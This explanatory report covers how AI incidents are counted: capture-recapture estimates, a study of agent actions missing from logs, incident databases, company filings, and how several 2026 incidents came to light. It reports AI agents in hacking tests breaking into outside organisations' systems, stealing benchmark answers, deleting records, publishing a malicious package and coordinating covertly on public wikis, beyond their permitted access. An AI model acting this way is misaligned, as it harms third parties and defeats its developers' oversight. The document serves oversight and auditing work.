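This is m / n₂ again, with the company's report as list 1 and the outsiders' knowledge as list 2. *On the Population Size Estimation from Dual-record System* (2015) gives this ratio as the standard estimate of one list's coverage. If a company has reported 12 incidents, including three of the six that outsiders know about, the report's completeness is 50% and the estimated total is 12 / 0.5 = 24.

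American health inspectors have done this with hospitals, by taking cases of patient harm they had identified for a 2022 report and looking for them in the hospitals' own incident systems. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published by the US health department's inspector general, found that half were missing, often because hospitals defined harm narrowly. The inspectors also followed 94 cases that the hospitals had recorded. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals were required to report 15 of these to outside bodies and had reported five, along with another seven that they reported voluntarily. Together, these figures suggest that about one case of harm in sixteen led to a report outside the hospital.

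The check gives the right answer only if the company is as likely to report an incident that outsiders know about as one that they don't. Let k be the share of all incidents that outsiders know about, c the share of those that the company reports, and u the share it reports of the rest. Its true completeness is:

kc + (1 − k)u

The check measures c, the share of the incidents known to outsiders that the company reported. Suppose that 50 incidents have happened and outsiders know of 20. The company reports 16 of those 20, but only 6 of the other 30. The check gives 16/20, or 80%, when the company has actually reported 22 of 50, or 44%. The estimated total is then 22 / 0.8 = 27.5 incidents instead of 50.

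A company has good reason to report what outsiders already know, because leaving it out would be embarrassing and including it does little further harm. The Soviet government behaved similarly. An American who compared the five stranded Luna probes with the Soviet announcements would have found that Moscow had acknowledged four of them, or 80%, though only under a false name. But it acknowledged only four of all 20 failures, or 20%, when the 15 launches that never reached orbit are included.

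Checking a public record against known incidents can make it look too complete if those incidents are mostly large, even when nobody is concealing anything. *WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count* (Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts, 2013) compared a sample of incidents from leaked US military logs with Iraq Body Count, a public tally based largely on press reports. The tally had likely matches for 94% of the incidents that killed 20 or more people, but for only 17% of those that killed one person. Someone who had tested the tally against well-known bombings would have thought it almost complete. Iraq Body Count's *Iraq War Logs* (2010) estimated that the logs contained 15,000 civilian deaths missing from the public record, most of them from incidents with one to three deaths.

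Outsiders can reduce the bias by counting an incident as reported only if the company disclosed it before learning that anyone else had noticed. OpenAI's acknowledgement of the wiki episode would not count, because it came a day after researchers had published their account. Outsiders can also calculate the share of incidents reported separately for large and small incidents. Neither step helps much when there are only a handful of cases. If a company has reported four of five known incidents, the 95% interval for its completeness runs from about 38% to 96%, even without any bias.

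### Counting the actions missing from an agent's logs

A developer's logs can be incomplete too, because the software that carries log records may crash or lose its connection. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested whether the overlap between several incomplete logs can show how many actions are missing from all of them. The paper counted any step that changes something or sends data out as an action, so most of the actions were harmless.

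Theodoro recorded AI agents working through queues of office tickets, then replayed the sessions from two programs that did not share a numbering system. A separate ledger held the true count, which the estimators never used. The estimates used three incomplete records: the agents' log, the access log of the system that received their requests, and the end state, which is what the actions had left behind when the run finished. About 40% of the actions were missing from the end state because later actions had undone or overwritten them.

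Each run in the main test replayed 24 sessions in about two minutes and contained 316 to 353 actions. During each run, the test software shut down the two relays that carried the logs and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. On average, 6.8% of the actions in a run were missing from all three records. Because an outage hit both logs at once, Theodoro merged them into one list and compared it with the end state, using the Lincoln-Petersen formula and an interval widened to allow for actions being lost in blocks.

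Theodoro planned 300 runs and excluded 23 that had technical faults, mostly, it seems, because the laptop had gone to sleep or was low on battery. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of the other 277 runs (97%). This met the target, set in advance, of showing that the interval would be right at least 90% of the time. The typical error was about four actions. If the excluded runs count as misses, the result is 269 of 300, which is too close to 90% to meet the target. That figure is probably too harsh, since the interval was right in 19 of the 20 excluded runs that left full records. A more serious limitation is that the runs drew repeatedly on the same 216 sessions, so they were not 300 separate tests.

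Estimates from the two logs alone, without the end state, were right in only 10 of the 277 runs and fell short by 54 actions on average. The logs had lost the same actions in the same outage, so their overlap was little help in estimating what both had missed. The radar and the listening posts in Turkey also shared a blind spot.

The end state was useful because the actions lost in the outages were unrelated to the actions it could show. It contained 59.6% of the actions that both logs had lost and 60.4% of the rest. In a separate experiment with simulated losses, Theodoro introduced a connection by making the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the end state could not show. Coverage, the share of intervals containing the true count, fell to 0.187, when it should have been about 0.95. The intervals were hardly any wider, so an auditor would have had no warning.

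Theodoro concludes that the estimate is reliable under six conditions, which an auditor has to check by examining how the system is built:

1. No trusted counter numbers every action. If one does, the auditor can simply read it.
2. Researchers can match records exactly. When Theodoro matched them by what the action did, coverage was 0.893 in one test environment and 0.401 in another. With exact identifiers it was about 0.95 in both.
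3. At least two logs record every action separately, and no log loses a whole batch at once. Coverage was 0.759 when agents could run many actions through a single command that the logs recorded as one entry. When the logs did list each action but lost a command's entries together, it was 0.469.
4. One of the records is of a different kind from the logs, as the end state was.
5. Actions that the logs lose together are as likely as any others to appear in that record.
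6. The interval allows for losses in blocks. With 12 consecutive actions lost at a time, an ordinary interval had a coverage of 0.566 and a wider one 0.952.

Auditors could also use a sequence counter, which numbers each action so that gaps show what is missing. In the main test, Theodoro's estimate was closer to the truth than a count of gaps in 223 of the 277 runs. But the gap count had less information, because it used only the numbers on surviving log entries and not the end state. The simulations compared the coverage of a counter with that of a log-linear estimate from three records, and each did better in some cases.

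| How records went missing | Three-record estimate | Sequence counter |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.952 | 0.944 |
| 20% more often if the end state could not show the action | 0.254 | 0.952 |
| In blocks of 12 actions | 0.574 | 0.000 |
| At a rate shared by all three records of a session | 0.194 | 0.480 |
| One at a time, with 5% of actions bypassing the counter | 0.926 | 0.002 |

(The 0.254 in the second row is for the same kind of loss as the 0.187 above, with different random draws.) The counter worked well when it numbered every action and the logs lost entries independently of one another. When 5% of the actions bypassed the counter, they received no number and so left no gap, and the counter almost never gave the right total. Both methods require access to the logs, which an outside observer normally lacks.

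## Public databases and company filings on AI incidents

Three public databases are the nearest AI equivalents of the Western launch lists. Their compilers have no sensors and depend mostly on journalists, who must hear of an incident and think it worth a story before it can be listed.

### How incidents get onto the lists

The AI Incident Database (AIID), launched in 2020, follows the model of databases in aviation and computer security. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether to admit it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

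Editors can record a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A case where a worker cuts the power to a dangerously moving robot can qualify, but one where the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down usually can't. Editors file risks that have not yet led to harm as "issues". OpenAI's disclosure that its models had used an internal repository as a message board would probably be filed as an issue, because the behavior apparently harmed nobody.

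The second database, AIAAIC, is named after the "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies" it covers. It also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication, but its scope is wider. One entry concerns Adobe's use of competitors' images to train an image generator, which Agarwal and Nene (2025) note in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* would not be an incident under every definition. AIAAIC's own definition requires that an event "becomes public", so it excludes failures that a company keeps secret.

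Software compiles the third list for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-monitoring service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day relate to AI. A small language model discards the ones that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and neither. The models then classify each article separately, and each event gets the most common label among its articles. The OECD puts the daily number of incidents and hazards at about 10 in one place and about 30 in another.

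| Database | Who decides | What qualifies | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Human editors | Alleged harm or near harm | 1,460 incidents in spring 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Human reviewers | Incidents and controversies | 905 entries in May 2024 |
| OECD monitor | Language models | Harm, or a plausible risk of it | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026 |

All three have grown since. AIID editors added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, reaching number 1618, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). The OECD's continuously updated monitor (OECD, 2025) showed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026. One of the newest entries covered a study in which AI agents in a simulation developed their own shorthand.

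### What counts as one incident

AIID editors attach later articles, lawsuits and official responses to the record of the original event. The OECD's software compares each new event with the ten most similar entries and uses a language model to determine whether they belong together. But it collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. This could include coverage of lawsuits, which may come years after the harm.

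For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

Conversely, a single AIID entry can cover hundreds of instances of harm. The 2026 guide also lets editors keep one record for a whole campaign and separate records for the events within it. Irregular's findings at four AI companies could therefore be entered as one, four or five records.

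### Why the rise in entries is not a failure rate

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. The annual figure stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's monthly count of incidents, which excludes hazards, peaked at 435 in January 2026.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that such counts combine three quantities:

entries = number of uses × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

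Only the middle term, incidents per use, is a failure rate. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, and the databases recorded the same share of incidents, a 55% increase in entries would mean that incidents per use fell by 22%. For most kinds of harm, nobody outside the companies knows the number of uses.

The chatbot cases are an exception, because OpenAI has published some relevant figures. It reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations that showed signs of suicidal planning, and it also reported how often its models responded badly. Mengesha and colleagues extended these figures to all chatbots in the United States. They estimated that people sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. By their estimate, the chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million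 in 2025.

The number of bad responses therefore rose by two-thirds, while their share of the conversations fell from 60% to 33%. Over the same period, matching AIID entries rose from two to twelve. Someone with only the database would have concluded that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous in these conversations. The estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use had risen while harm per use had fallen at only 59%, and assigned most of the rest to "unclassifiable".

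Press attention can raise or lower the share of incidents recorded. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public interest in AI brings more reports to AIID, but that individual incidents attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. It suggests that growing underreporting is the stronger effect. The OECD says that incidents have recently received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That could mean that AI has become safer, or only that journalists are writing more about AI companies' products and finances.

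Analysts can try to correct for changes in public attention. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) includes Google search trends in its model, so that a surge of public interest is less likely to be mistaken for a surge of harm. The model also adjusts for reporting delays of days to months, which make the most recent incident counts too low.

Changes in definitions and methods make the trend even harder to interpret. The OECD switched to language models in November 2024, between the two years that people now most want to compare, and has been reclassifying its older entries since. AIID has had trouble deciding what counts as an incident. By December 2022 it had a backlog of submissions that did not meet its definition, according to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022). There was still no agreed definition in July 2025,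 according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

A survey of businesses by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey suggests a less dramatic trend than the databases do. In the survey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024 and 8% did in 2025. Among those affected, however, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey left out China, and businesses could report only the incidents they had noticed.

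The lists are also unrepresentative. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an event and a database entry. Somebody has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and pass the record on, and then whoever runs the database has to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If 70% of incidents passed each filter, only 12% would be listed. Dramatic events reported in English get through most easily. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that gradual harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce an event to report.

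### What companies told their investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, have to describe their material risks in public filings, meaning risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Companies can be liable for misleading statements, so these filings are more formal than a blog post.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared these filings with the three databases. After merging duplicate records, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI in at least one incident. They used language models to assign each incident to one of 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, and to label the passages about AI in the filings with the same types. The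 models' labels agreed closely with a person's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

The sample then shrank to 1,901 incidents, because 6,771 involved no SEC-registered company and another 329 lacked a suitable filing either before or after the incident.

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
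| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

The companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%.

The table covers types of risk, and a company could disclose the type without mentioning the event. In November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned investors in January that its AI work might create risks related to "harmful content", among many other things. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore count the incident in the first row. In April 2026 hackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. Meta had already warned of such attacks, and in its next filing it extended the warning to users of AI agents without acknowledging that an attack had happened.

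With the Cosmos name, Moscow did roughly the opposite: it acknowledged the particular spacecraft but concealed what had gone wrong.

The share of incidents that filings cover is an upper limit because the matching is lenient. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 94 incidents from the first row and found that the matched passage described the right kind of harm in 89. In 43 of those 89, the passage referred only to the company's AI in general or to a different system. Even if a warning about any AI harm counted as a match, 26% of the 1,901 incidents would still have no match.

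Dates could also have distorted the result, because databases often list an incident long after it began. Where both dates are known, the median gap is 117 days. Using the later date gives companies credit for warnings they filed after the harm had started, but 47% of incidents still fall in the bottom row.

Company filings covered the relevant type of risk in 67% of system failures, meaning cases where the AI made an error, broke down or came under attack, but in only 2% of cases of harm to society as a whole, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies mostly disclose harms that can cost them money, and disinformation rarely gives any one person grounds to sue.

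System failures are the category closest to the agent incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere. The share of them with no matching warning fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. But companies don't seem to have been responding to their own failures. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of risk, and only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Most companies added their warnings at about the same time, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

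A company did not necessarily hide an incident in the bottom row. A misleading answer from a chatbot may be too minor to matter to investors in a company as large as Alphabet, and Allmendinger and colleagues do not claim that any omission broke the law. The 1.7% figure also covers only SEC filings, and a company may have described an incident on its website or reported it to another regulator.

The sample leaves out private companies, which is a bigger limitation for judging AI developers. It includes Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft but not Anthropic or OpenAI, even though OpenAI was involved in more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

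The 1.7% figure resembles the completeness check described earlier, but it can't be used to estimate the total number of incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues started from the databases, so they could not find incidents that appeared only in a filing.

### Whether the overlap could reveal a hidden total

Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate of the number of AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues cite an epidemiological paper on the method, but they use the database counts only as a lower bound.

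Of the 9,001 merged incidents, 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor, and the other 2,872 were in AIID, AIAAIC or both. If the two hand-edited databases were treated as one list, and half of its incidents were also in the OECD monitor, the two-list formula would give a total of about 15,000 incidents. If only a quarter were, the total would be about 27,000.

Neither figure would be very reliable. Mengesha and colleagues think AIID and the OECD monitor probably draw on largely the same sources, so the lists are not independent, which tends to make the estimate too low. The compilers also exchange material directly. Agarwal and Nene report that by May 2024 AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the 657 incidents in AIID, and four named contributors had supplied about half of the total.

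Duplicates and general articles in the OECD monitor would push the estimate the other way, as would missed matches. Allmendinger and colleagues told their language models to keep two records separate when in doubt, because wrongly merging them would erase an incident. That was sensible for their study, but it makes missed matches more likely. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel the effect of shared news sources.

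The chatbot cases from 2025 illustrate how far off the answer could be. AIID listed six individual cases and the OECD monitor listed three. If only one case was on both lists, the formula would give a total of 18. Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimated that chatbots responded badly in 4 million conversations that year. Most of those conversations probably caused no injury that a newspaper could have reported, so they had almost no chance of reaching either list.

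A more useful comparison would need a list that was not compiled from news reports. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor, which might include harms that journalists missed. But a lawsuit also requires someone outside the company to know that something went wrong, so court records would probably contain few of the incidents confined to a developer's own computers.

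## How AI companies' 2026 security incidents became known

In 2026 the public learned of several cases in which AI agents had entered or misused other organisations' computers. Depending on the case, the first news came from a victim, a developer searching its own records, unnamed insiders, a government institute or a group of volunteers.

### What Hugging Face and OpenAI each noticed

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems over a weekend. The company's monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise, had detected the intruder. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that Hugging Face had told law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the agent.

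Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. While being tested on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, they had broken in to steal the answers. The dates below come from Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Staff trace an alert to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue |
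| 5 July | | After a second alert, staff take a compromised internal server offline |
| 7 July | | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break in, and monitoring detects them | |
| 16 July | Announces the intrusion, source unknown | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | | A third alert reveals agents misusing OpenAI's own systems |
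| 20 July | Tells OpenAI that an OpenAI server's name appears in its evidence | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere |
| 21 July | | Announces that its models were responsible |

On 17 July, OpenAI was asking about a break-in that its own agents had carried out. The alert of 19 July came six days after the intrusion had ended and concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's own network. Staff did not connect the two until the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI's first public statement was more flattering. After describing the intrusion, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally".

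In May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not realize those messages were significant, even after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI now accepts that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the period from 26 June to 13 July, so the account of how OpenAI made the connection on 19 and 20 July rests on the company's own report.

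### Could Hugging Face have named the source?

Hugging Face had better evidence than most victims would have. While stopping the intrusion, its staff recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Some of the recovered entries were answers submitted to the ExploitGym test. The server name in Hugging Face's evidence pointed to OpenAI, which the answers alone would not have done because outsiders maintain the test.

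Hugging Face could therefore probably have identified OpenAI as a suspect on its own, although it is unclear when its staff noticed the name. Proving what had happened would have been harder, because the same evidence would have fitted a criminal who had broken into OpenAI and was attacking other companies from there. Establishing that OpenAI itself was running the test, and that one of the two models was an unreleased prototype, required OpenAI's records. The police might eventually have obtained them. Hugging Face had filed its complaint before it knew who was responsible, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw the complaint.

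The investigation also required resources that a smaller victim might lack. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the evidence contained so many attack commands. It then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that it said would usually take days.

Some of the other victims would have had much less evidence of a breach. On 28 July OpenAI said that during the incident its models had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. In two of them the models only read data, which an owner would have had little reason to notice. The next day Mills reported, citing an unnamed source, that an agent had also accessed something belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. OpenAI's August report confirmed the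 Modal connection but still identified another affected service only as "Organization 1".

### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, responded to OpenAI's announcement by searching its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and that by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about internet access. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but the test machines were online. Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations, in the earliest cases in April.

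Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. By the time it published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

The models had nevertheless left traces on other people's computers. One of them scanned about 9,000 internet targets. Another published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python users install code. PyPI's security system removed the package automatically after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it, including a security company's malware scanner. An outsider had detected part of the incident as it happened, but there is no sign that anyone connected the package with Anthropic.

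In a third case, a model mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The deletion appears in the fuller account that Anthropic published on 9 September but not in its July account.

The September account also added a fourth incident, from January 2026. The first review had missed it because the AI agent it relied on to search the records overlooked a set of tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic's staff found these tests in August while preparing files for METR, which had agreed to investigate, so the outside investigation helped uncover the incident before METR had read anything.

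Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* expresses doubt that many other developers could run a search that large.

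Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but a weak test of the search. A method that caught only half of such incidents would still catch all four about one time in sixteen (0.5⁴). Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search. In separate tests, its new monitors for reckless behaviour would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the internet it was using as a simulation. The wider search did find that case, but Claude might have made a similar mistake with a transcript that nobody had already identified.

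### How Meta's case came out

Meta's case became public through a leak. In early August, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that, according to people familiar with the matter, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company and changed its internal systems. Meta then confirmed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in "a third-party service". According to a Reuters report carried by Shepparton News, Meta blamed the model's internet access on a misconfiguration by Irregular.

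Huo (2026), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, called the statement "very brief and vague". CyberInsider reported that Meta did not name the victim or confirm which model was involved. It also remains unclear when the break-in happened, who noticed it first and whether the victim knew.

Irregular said the cause was the same problem with its test environment that had affected Anthropic. Irregular notified the other companies in late July, but it learned of Anthropic's incidents from Anthropic, on July 27. It may then have checked its tests for other clients, including Meta and Google.

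An earlier Meta incident had come out in much the same way. In March an AI agent gave a Meta employee bad technical advice, and for almost two hours employees could access company and user data they were not authorised to see. *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (Bonifield, 2026) credits the first report to The Information, which also broke the August story. The exposure took place inside Meta, so an outsider would have had little chance of detecting it without a source in the company.

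### A government test and a search for rogue agents

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the PyPI package, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, unlike in the Irregular cases. Because the institute ran the test, it could see what had happened without asking Anthropic for records.

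The researchers who uncovered OpenAI's use of the German wiki had no such access. They belonged to a group called the Nightingale collective and began looking for AI agents on the open internet after the Hugging Face break-in. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they asked a language model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website an agent might be able to write on. Its suggestions included old wikis, which they then searched.

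The agents had started posting lists of links on the wiki on 24 May. A volunteer moderator noticed nine days later, on 2 June, and cleaned up what looked like spam. Nobody outside OpenAI recognised the posts as the work of AI agents until late August, three months after they began, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*.

The evidence suggested that the agents were OpenAI's, and the company confirmed this when it acknowledged the episode. The agents, which used 3,700 different names, identified themselves as OpenAI's, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reported that about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Neither fact was proof, because anyone can type a false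 name and many companies rent computers from Azure.

OpenAI officials had already known for weeks, according to Satter, a Reuters reporter. Reuters' sources said that other people at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. Willison could not see why OpenAI would hide something when the evidence was on dozens of public websites. Hiding it might not have seemed such a foolish risk at the time, since the posts had been public all summer and no outsider had understood them.

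Once people knew what to look for, they found more of the agents' activity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a schoolteacher and more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites. Vanderbilt University's public traffic statistics showed agents requesting a single news page tens of thousands of times. Satter and Seetharaman quote Andrew Yoon, a researcher who counted 18 previously undisclosed sites and thought it "almost certain" that there was more to find. These tallies overlap, so they should not be added together. Much of the activity was fairly mild, and Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) judged it closer to spam than to hacking.

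### Would anyone else have found them?

In the table below, the delay is the time from the start of the activity to its first detection. A "yes" in the last column means the public would have learned of the event, though perhaps not its cause, even if the developer had said nothing.

| Case | First to detect it | Delay | Who attributed it | Known if the developer had stayed silent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
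| Hugging Face intrusion, July | Hugging Face | About 2 days | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's evidence | Yes, but perhaps not the source |
| Three Anthropic incidents, from April | Anthropic | Up to 3 months | Anthropic | Probably not |
| Fourth Anthropic incident, January | Anthropic | About 7 months | Anthropic | Probably not |
| Meta model's break-in, disclosed in August | Unclear | Unclear | Unnamed insiders, then Meta | Yes, through the leak |
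| Meta data exposure, March | Presumably Meta | Probably under 2 hours | Press reports | Only through a leak |
| UK institute's test of Claude | The institute | Unclear | The institute | Yes |
| OpenAI agents on the German wiki, from May | A moderator, as spam | 9 days | Outside researchers, then OpenAI | Yes |

*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), published on 8 August, called for independent checks on AI companies. Andrew Freedman runs the advocacy group Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University. They wrote that the public knew of the hacking at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta only because the companies had chosen to reveal it. If OpenAI or Anthropic had kept quiet, they argued, "there is no independent institution that would have discovered these incidents", confirmed what had happened or required disclosure.

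This was probably true of Anthropic's incidents. The victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and PyPI had removed a package without anyone tracing it to a test. Irregular had the best chance of discovering the incidents independently, but it was Anthropic's contractor and had not discovered them in the months since they happened.

Hugging Face, however, discovered its intruder and told the public before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. Freedman and Hadfield mention that Hugging Face noticed the activity, so they may have meant that no organization had the job of finding such incidents. On that reading they were largely right about discovery, because Hugging Face is a private company that happened to be the victim, and another victim might have repaired the damage and said nothing. They were also partly right about confirmation, since only OpenAI could readily show that the agents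 were taking its own test. But Hugging Face had already brought in law enforcement, which could have investigated even without OpenAI's cooperation.

They were wrong about Meta, whose statement came after the leak. And four days before their article appeared, a government institute had reported an incident it had found itself, though only in a test it was running. A month later, the Nightingale researchers showed that people with no official role could find incidents on public websites, but the researchers would have had no comparable way to search the private systems that Claude had entered.

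A developer's legal duty to report an incident is a separate question. OpenAI filed a report on the wiki with the European Commission, which would not tell The Next Web when it received the report (*OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki, the Commission says*).

### What a handful of cases cannot show about frequency

The incidents were spread over months, but their disclosures came close together. Anthropic's four dated from January onwards, and the wiki posts from May. A plot of the cases by disclosure date would show a sudden rise in July and August, in large part because people had started looking. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, which may have led Irregular to check its other clients' tests. The Nightingale researchers also started looking because of the Hugging Face case. If Hugging Face's monitoring had failed that weekend, several of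 the other incidents might still be unknown.

The incidents are also not independent of one another. All four of Anthropic's incidents and the one at Meta occurred in tests that the contractor Irregular had left connected to the internet. They are good evidence of a problem at that contractor, but of little use for estimating how often models break into other companies' systems in ordinary use. Anthropic was running its models without the safeguards it applies to released products, and it had asked them to hack something.

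Dividing by the number of records does not give a useful failure rate either. In Anthropic's first review, six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. After the wider search, it was seven in 481 million, or one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because Anthropic added hundreds of millions of transcripts, many from work unrelated to hacking. A more informative rate would count only hacking tests that were actually connected to the internet, though it would apply only to those tests.

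A company that has disclosed no incidents may have had none, or it may not have looked for them. Anthropic's first review missed one of the four incidents the company now knows about, and a company that stopped there would have reported three in good faith. The Decoder reported that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Some of those may have been much milder than a break-in, so they can't simply be added to the cases in the table.

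The delays in the table are probably shorter than is typical, because the table includes only incidents that someone has already found. An incident from early 2026 that comes to light in 2028 would have a delay of two years, but no one can list it yet.

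## Why outside counting misses failures inside an AI company

American analysts could count Soviet launches without Soviet help because five conditions usually held:

1. A launch gave off traces that its owner could not suppress, such as the heat of the engines and the radar echo of anything left in orbit.
2. Launches were few, large and separate. The Soviet Union made 44 Luna launches in 18 years.
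3. Facts from outside the programme, such as the launch windows for Venus and Mars, revealed what a launch was for and helped analysts count the attempts.
4. The sensors belonged to the observers, so Soviet officials could not switch them off or edit the recordings.
5. Archives later opened, and historians could check the count.

None of these held every time. The horizon hid rockets that failed early, and in February 1969 analysts thought preparations for two launches were for only one. When all five held, as they did for the six planetary launches on the CIA's September 1962 list, the count was correct.

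Whether an AI failure can meet the same conditions depends mostly on how far its effects travel. A released model may harm a member of the public, or an agent may break into a third party's computers. A failure may also stay inside the company, during internal use. Finally, someone may steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. (Theft by a person is strictly a security failure and not an incident, unless the model copied itself out.)

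### Who would hold a trace

| Failure | What the developer holds | Who else could hold a trace | What that trace may leave unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to a member of the public | The conversation, unless someone has deleted it | The user, relatives, doctors, police and courts | Whether the AI caused the harm |
| Intrusion into a third party | The agent's log | The victim, hosting services and web archives | Which company ran the agent, and why |
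| Failure confined to internal use | The agent's log, if there is one | Usually nobody, apart from staff or a contractor | Almost everything |
| Theft of a model | Access records, if the thief left any | The thief, network operators and perhaps intelligence agencies | Whether the data was a model at all |

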